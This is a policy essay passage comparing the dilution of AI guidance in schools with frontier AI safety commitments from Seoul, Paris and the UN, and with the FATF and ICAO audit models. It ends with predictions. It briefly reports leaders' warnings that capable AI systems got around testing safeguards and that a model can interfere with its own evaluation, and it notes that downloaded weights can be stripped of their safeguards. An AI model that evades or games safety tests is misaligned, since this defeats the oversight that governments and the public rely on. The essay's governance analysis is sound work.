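There is a good case for letting teachers decide how students use AI. A translation lecturer may want students to work unaided for a term, while an engineering lecturer wants them to use every tool they will meet at work. A central office can't write one rule that suits both. Ho and colleagues call the Canadian practice of delegating to instructors defensible for this reason, and they give an example of how little a central office may know. Twelve of the 27 institutions mention computer code in their guidance, but none names an AI coding assistant or gives substantive advice on attributing generated code, so imposing that guidance on computing lecturers would not help them.

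Central decisions aren't always better for students. Under a formal procedure at the Southern Alberta Institute of Technology, students who enrol are taken to have agreed that staff may submit their written work to an approved AI tool for feedback. Kwantlen requires explicit consent. The Albertan rule is clear, institution-wide and easy to follow, but it removes a choice that students elsewhere still have.

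The argument against leaving decisions to teachers is that they often lack the means to make them. Sánchez-Torres and colleagues report that McDonald and colleagues, who studied 116 American research universities, warned that guidance of this kind can burden teaching staff. A student taking five courses may also face five different rules. Some questions can't be settled by a teacher's professional judgement, such as how long a company keeps the essays that pupils paste into its chatbot. *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined guidelines from 43 universities in 12 countries. Those written for teaching staff tended to present privacy as one academic value among others, alongside fairness and responsible learning, which left people to work out for themselves what to do. Those written for IT departments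 addressed privacy through risk assessments and monitoring.

It makes sense to divide decisions about AI according to who has the knowledge to make them. Teachers know best whether AI would help or spoil a given assignment. They can't find out whether a product is safe to receive pupils' work, but a university, district or ministry can. Many Canadian institutions already divide decisions this way, since 23 of the 27 name approved or restricted tools while most leave course rules to instructors. National bodies could take on more of this vetting. The OECD's *Policies supporting responsible and systematic GenAI adoption in higher education* describes governments starting to develop common approaches to compliance and procurement, which would spare each campus from investigating the same chatbot.

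By that standard, the universities do better than the schools. All but one of the Canadian institutions provide or expect statements on AI in course outlines, and 56% of the American research universities in McDonald's study supply sample statements. Lecturers at those American universities have been told that the decision is theirs and given a starting point. Most American schoolteachers who use AI to grade have had no such guidance, because nobody at their school has raised the subject. This silence is hard to describe as trust in their professional judgement. If a parent challenged a grade, these teachers would have to defend a practice that their school had neither approved nor forbidden.

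## What the education case suggests about international AI safety norms

An AI safety norm is a shared standard meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as testing a model before release. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which only a few companies can build. Most are also soft law, like UNESCO's advice to schools, so by analogy one might expect countries to reinterpret them in similar ways.

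1. In education, governments readily accept general principles. They tend to weaken clauses that need money or an outside check, and they give loose terms such as "safe" their own meanings.
2. AI safety norms face similar pressures. They are mostly voluntary and loosely worded, and the governments and companies they would restrain help to write them and then decide what they require.
3. Governments and companies will therefore sign safety norms in growing numbers and keep the wording, but drop or soften outside testing, fixed risk limits and deadlines.

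The second step is the most open to doubt, because some causes of what happened in education are specific to schools, such as the teacher's traditional authority over marks. Other causes could operate anywhere. For example, nobody outside Wales checks whether Welsh schools assess their chatbots, and a laboratory might also go unchecked. The first step has limits too, because the clause-by-clause evidence comes mainly from two rich countries.

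A little evidence suggests the same pattern in general AI laws. Okolo and Raji describe a Nigerian bill on the use of AI that provides for risk assessment but, unlike the EU's AI Act, doesn't sort risks into levels. Critics of a 2023 Kenyan bill say it lacks effective enforcement.

### What the safety norms ask for

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises them as three expected outcomes. Broadly, companies should manage the risks of their models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about their methods with outsiders, including governments.

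The companies also made a firmer promise that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out which risks it considered intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risks below that level. Few of the documents on AI in schools contain anything as strict. But each company sets its own threshold, so two companies can release equally dangerous models without either breaking its promise.

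The commitments are voluntary, and the UK government classifies *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as "Guidance". More companies had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Two and a half years later, governments and companies signed another declaration in Paris that still contained no shared limits.

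At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's testing institute that access.

By September 2026, some governments wanted more than promises. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders warned that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

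Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies signed alongside governments. The full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) refers to the September call, but its clause on testing is much weaker.

| Subject | What the signatories promise | What they leave open |
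|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators" | They do so only "where appropriate" |
| Shutdown | Developers build ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use | Who decides when to use them |
| Test results | Everyone publishes "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format | Who decides what is sensitive |
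| Incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting | Whether to set up a joint mechanism at all |
| Whistleblowers | Policy makers offer confidential channels | When these will exist |
| Liability | Policy makers "recognize the need" for clear laws | Who would pay |

The shutdown clause is the strongest, since it covers models that a company has not released. The testing clause is clearly diluted compared with September, because it keeps the idea of independent evaluation but makes it conditional. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country that has no such standards. The declaration sets no deadline and makes no body responsible for checking progress. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks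 enforcement power.

The text of the Paris Call began to vary almost at once, much as UNESCO's age limit did in summaries. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy, the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lacks the word "verification", the most demanding of the four. An official in Ottawa who works from that page won't see it. Canadian officials first posted their page about an hour before the French one, so they may have used an earlier draft.

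The list of signatories changed too. Canada listed six states and ten companies, and the Dutch government listed nine of each a day later. By 23 November, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign at the time either.

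The UN's work includes far more countries but requires less of them. A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 set up a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. The panel's forty experts assess the evidence but have no power over governments or companies. GDN Online reports that the first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, was "not intended to forge a treaty". But it brought in 111 countries that had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

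At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). In the UN's own news report, which allAfrica carried, he asks them to "begin discussions" on one, which would be much easier for a government to do.

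Guterres wants the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent evaluation and help for countries that can't afford them. He cannot require any state to agree, and is close to what Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm entrepreneur. He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide whether to continue.

The main binding exception is the EU's AI Act. Legislators postponed its duties for high-risk systems, but it also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These requirements apply only to models on the EU market.

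### Five points of comparison

| Point | AI in schools | Frontier AI safety | Effect on safety norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nearly every government and millions of teachers | A few companies and governments | Easier, unless a major actor refuses |
| Cost of compliance | Training and staff, often from small budgets | Testing is affordable, delay is expensive | Easier for testing, harder for restraint |
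| Ability to verify | Classrooms are numerous but not secret | Few sites, mostly closed to outsiders | Harder at present |
| Rivalry between states | Weak | Strong, above all between the US and China | Harder |
| Severity of harm | Mostly gradual and individual | Potentially catastrophic | Easier to sign, riskier to dilute |

Education norms have to persuade ministries, then universities or districts, then teachers, and each can change the norm. Safety norms have a much shorter path. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that training a leading model would cost $1 billion by 2027, which almost no one could afford. The people whose decisions matter are few enough to meet in one room, and some of them met in Paris.

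With so few actors, though, each refusal matters more. Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third of all states is of little use here, since 64 governments without a frontier company could sign the Paris Call without affecting the most dangerous models. Companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, also add actors, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. The Paris signatories acknowledge this risk.

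Money is less of an obstacle to AI safety norms than to education norms. A ministry that promises to train its teachers needs funding every year, whereas a company that can spend a billion dollars on a model can afford outside testers. Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Call, has no frontier company to restrain. Developers worry more about delay, because a rival may release first. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Express Tribune. Norms that call only for testing should therefore spread more easily than norms that call for a company to stop.

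Compliance with AI safety norms is currently harder to verify than compliance with education guidance. A researcher who wants to know whether teachers overrule grading software can survey them or observe their classes. Nobody can examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission, which may be slow to arrive, judging by the Bletchley promise. The model can also interfere with the test, as the leaders noted in September, while essay-grading software does not. In the long run, verification should be easier because inspecting a few companies takes far less work than inspecting every school, but this depends on inspectors getting access.

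Rivalry hardly affects education guidance, since Sweden gains nothing if Norway keeps chatbots away from ten-year-olds. But if an American company delays a model for safety reasons, its government may worry that a Chinese competitor will not. The United States and the Soviet Union managed to limit nuclear weapons while they were bitter rivals, so The Express Tribune goes too far in describing international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China seek the upper hand. The nuclear limits were largely in areas where each side could check the other, though, and AI doesn't yet have an equivalent of counting missile silos from a satellite.

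The severity of AI's risks ought to help international safety norms take hold. The UN's scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", on its own or through malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

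However, attention to a possible AI catastrophe has not yet produced many signatures. At the same Paris forum, dozens of countries signed a separate declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Finnemore and Sikkink would expect this, because norms about harm to vulnerable people spread easily between countries. Parents can already see a chatbot harming a child, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe and experts disagree about how likely one is.

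Dilution also matters more when the possible harm is severe, so a safety norm can spread as widely as an education norm and still fail. If nine in ten schools protect their pupils' data, most pupils are better off. But if nine in ten AI companies test their models properly and the tenth releases one that helps someone make a pathogen, the other nine have achieved very little.

Verification and rivalry seem to matter most. A government is more likely to accept a limit if it can see its rival complying, so better verification would reduce the effect of rivalry. Having few actors or plenty of money would not help much without verification.

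### How finance and aviation made checks count

Other international standards began with weak legal force and gained strength because outsiders checked whether countries followed them. Guterres made the comparison in his *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* remarks, arguing that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account.

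The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Officials from other countries visit each one, compare its laws with the recommendations, and judge whether the laws work in practice. A country that does badly normally has a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF can agree a plan with deadlines and put the country on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list. The country comes off the list only after inspectors return and confirm the changes.

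Banks become more cautious about grey-listed countries because they could face trouble with their regulators, even though the FATF doesn't fine anyone or tell banks to avoid those countries. Payments then become slower and more expensive. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The true effect may be smaller, since listed countries often have other problems that deter investors. Pakistan spent more than four years on the list and had to complete 34 actions before it came off in October 2022.

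Even so, outside checks don't remove decoupling. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International rules require such firms to establish who their customers are. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification, and firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure, followed the rules better than firms in rich countries. In 2016, FATF assessors found that the United States failed the standard on revealing who owns companies, but the FATF never grey-listed it.

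Aviation safety norms rest on a binding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, but a member state may depart from a safety standard if it notifies the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible. ICAO had little idea how far its members complied until it began compulsory audits in 1999. Its auditors inspect the government regulator instead of the airlines, checking, for example, whether it has qualified inspectors and whether it examines an airline properly before licensing it. If they find a serious danger that the state doesn't fix, ICAO tells the other members and the public.

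As with the grey list, others impose the penalty. In early 2015 auditors found that Thailand's regulator was not licensing airlines properly. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. In December the United States, which runs its own assessments, downgraded Thailand, preventing its airlines from opening new American routes. Thailand replaced its regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

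Both systems need standards precise enough for an inspector to judge, inspectors from outside the country, published results, and someone with a reason to act on them. AI safety has little of this. The Paris signatories want common technical standards but have not written them. Their closest counterpart to an airline regulator is a national authority such as Britain's testing institute, and an ICAO-style audit would check whether such authorities are competent and have real access to models. At first, only the few countries that host frontier developers would need one.

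The lack of a penalty is a harder problem. Macron argued in his message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to get access to markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted companies to be allowed to sell a model only if governments could cut it off in an emergency. Barbados buys too little AI to insist on this alone, but the EU or a large group of countries might be able to. They would be taking a risk, because their own businesses rely on the models. The American exception in money laundering is a warning, because the countries that host most of the frontier companies are also the hardest to put on a list.

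### Is education a poor guide or a warning?

The best argument against comparing education guidance with AI safety norms is that education guidance was meant to change from country to country. Schools have different languages, exams and ideas of childhood, and the OECD and the European Commission invite users to adapt their framework. Japan's decision to put AI literacy in an existing part of its curriculum was a sensible use of the guidance. Japan has no similar reason to adapt the rule that a model should not help build a biological weapon.

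Governments also behave differently when they fear for their security. They have not set up an equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force for chatbots in schools because a badly validated tutoring program is unlikely to kill anyone. Aviation regulators accepted audits after weak oversight had contributed to fatal crashes. On this view, UNESCO's guidance stayed non-binding because the stakes were modest, and a serious AI accident could change governments' attitude to inspection faster than declarations would. The main actors differ too. Companies will carry out most safety norms, and how a Welsh head teacher uses guidance on a government website is poor evidence of how OpenAI will treat a promise to a president.

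The best argument for the comparison is that education was the easier case. No government loses an advantage over a rival by testing its schools' software, hardly anyone opposes protecting pupils, and one competent body could test a product for a whole country. Australia and Wales could both afford such a body, yet both weakened UNESCO's demand for official validation, and Australian officials were still working on a replacement more than two years later. If governments are slow to arrange an outside check that is cheap and uncontroversial, there is little reason to expect them to move faster when a check would delay a product worth billions.

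The weakening is also already visible in the safety texts. Mandatory testing in September became testing "where appropriate" in November, and the shared thresholds that 27 nations promised in 2024 have not appeared in later texts. The comparison with schools makes this weakening look less like an accident of one meeting.

The warning is the better argument, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the three steps suggest. The education case is good evidence about outside checks, which meet the same resistance in both fields from those who would be subject to them. It is much weaker evidence about whether meanings will drift, because engineers can define a dangerous capability more precisely than anyone can define "human-centred". It also can't show what governments would do after a disaster.

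### Three predictions

If the education pattern holds, countries will adopt shared language on AI safety before they create any power to inspect. By the end of 2027, UN members or G20 leaders will have endorsed a common text that calls for testing frontier models, but it will give no outside body the right to examine a model without its developer's consent. They could do so at the UN dialogue, which meets again in New York in 2027, or at that year's G20, which includes both the United States and China. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the British government wants to take international AI norms to that G20. The prediction would be wrong if an outside body gained a right of inspection, which would show that higher stakes do change behaviour, or if no common text were endorsed, which would suggest that rivalry can prevent even shared language.

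Governments will probably also be quicker to sign the Paris Call than to pass national laws on testing. By 9 November 2027, a year after the Call, at least 36 governments will have signed it, twice Macron's figure for November 2026. Fewer than a quarter of them will have passed a new law since signing that requires someone other than the developer to test a frontier model before release.

The third prediction concerns Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, which all signed the Paris Call and build large general-purpose models. Unless a major market makes outside testing a condition of sale, at least one of them will release a new flagship model before the end of 2027 without published findings from an outside evaluator who tested it before release. If all five publish such findings for every flagship release without a government requiring it, voluntary safety norms will have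 worked better than UNESCO's request for validated school software.
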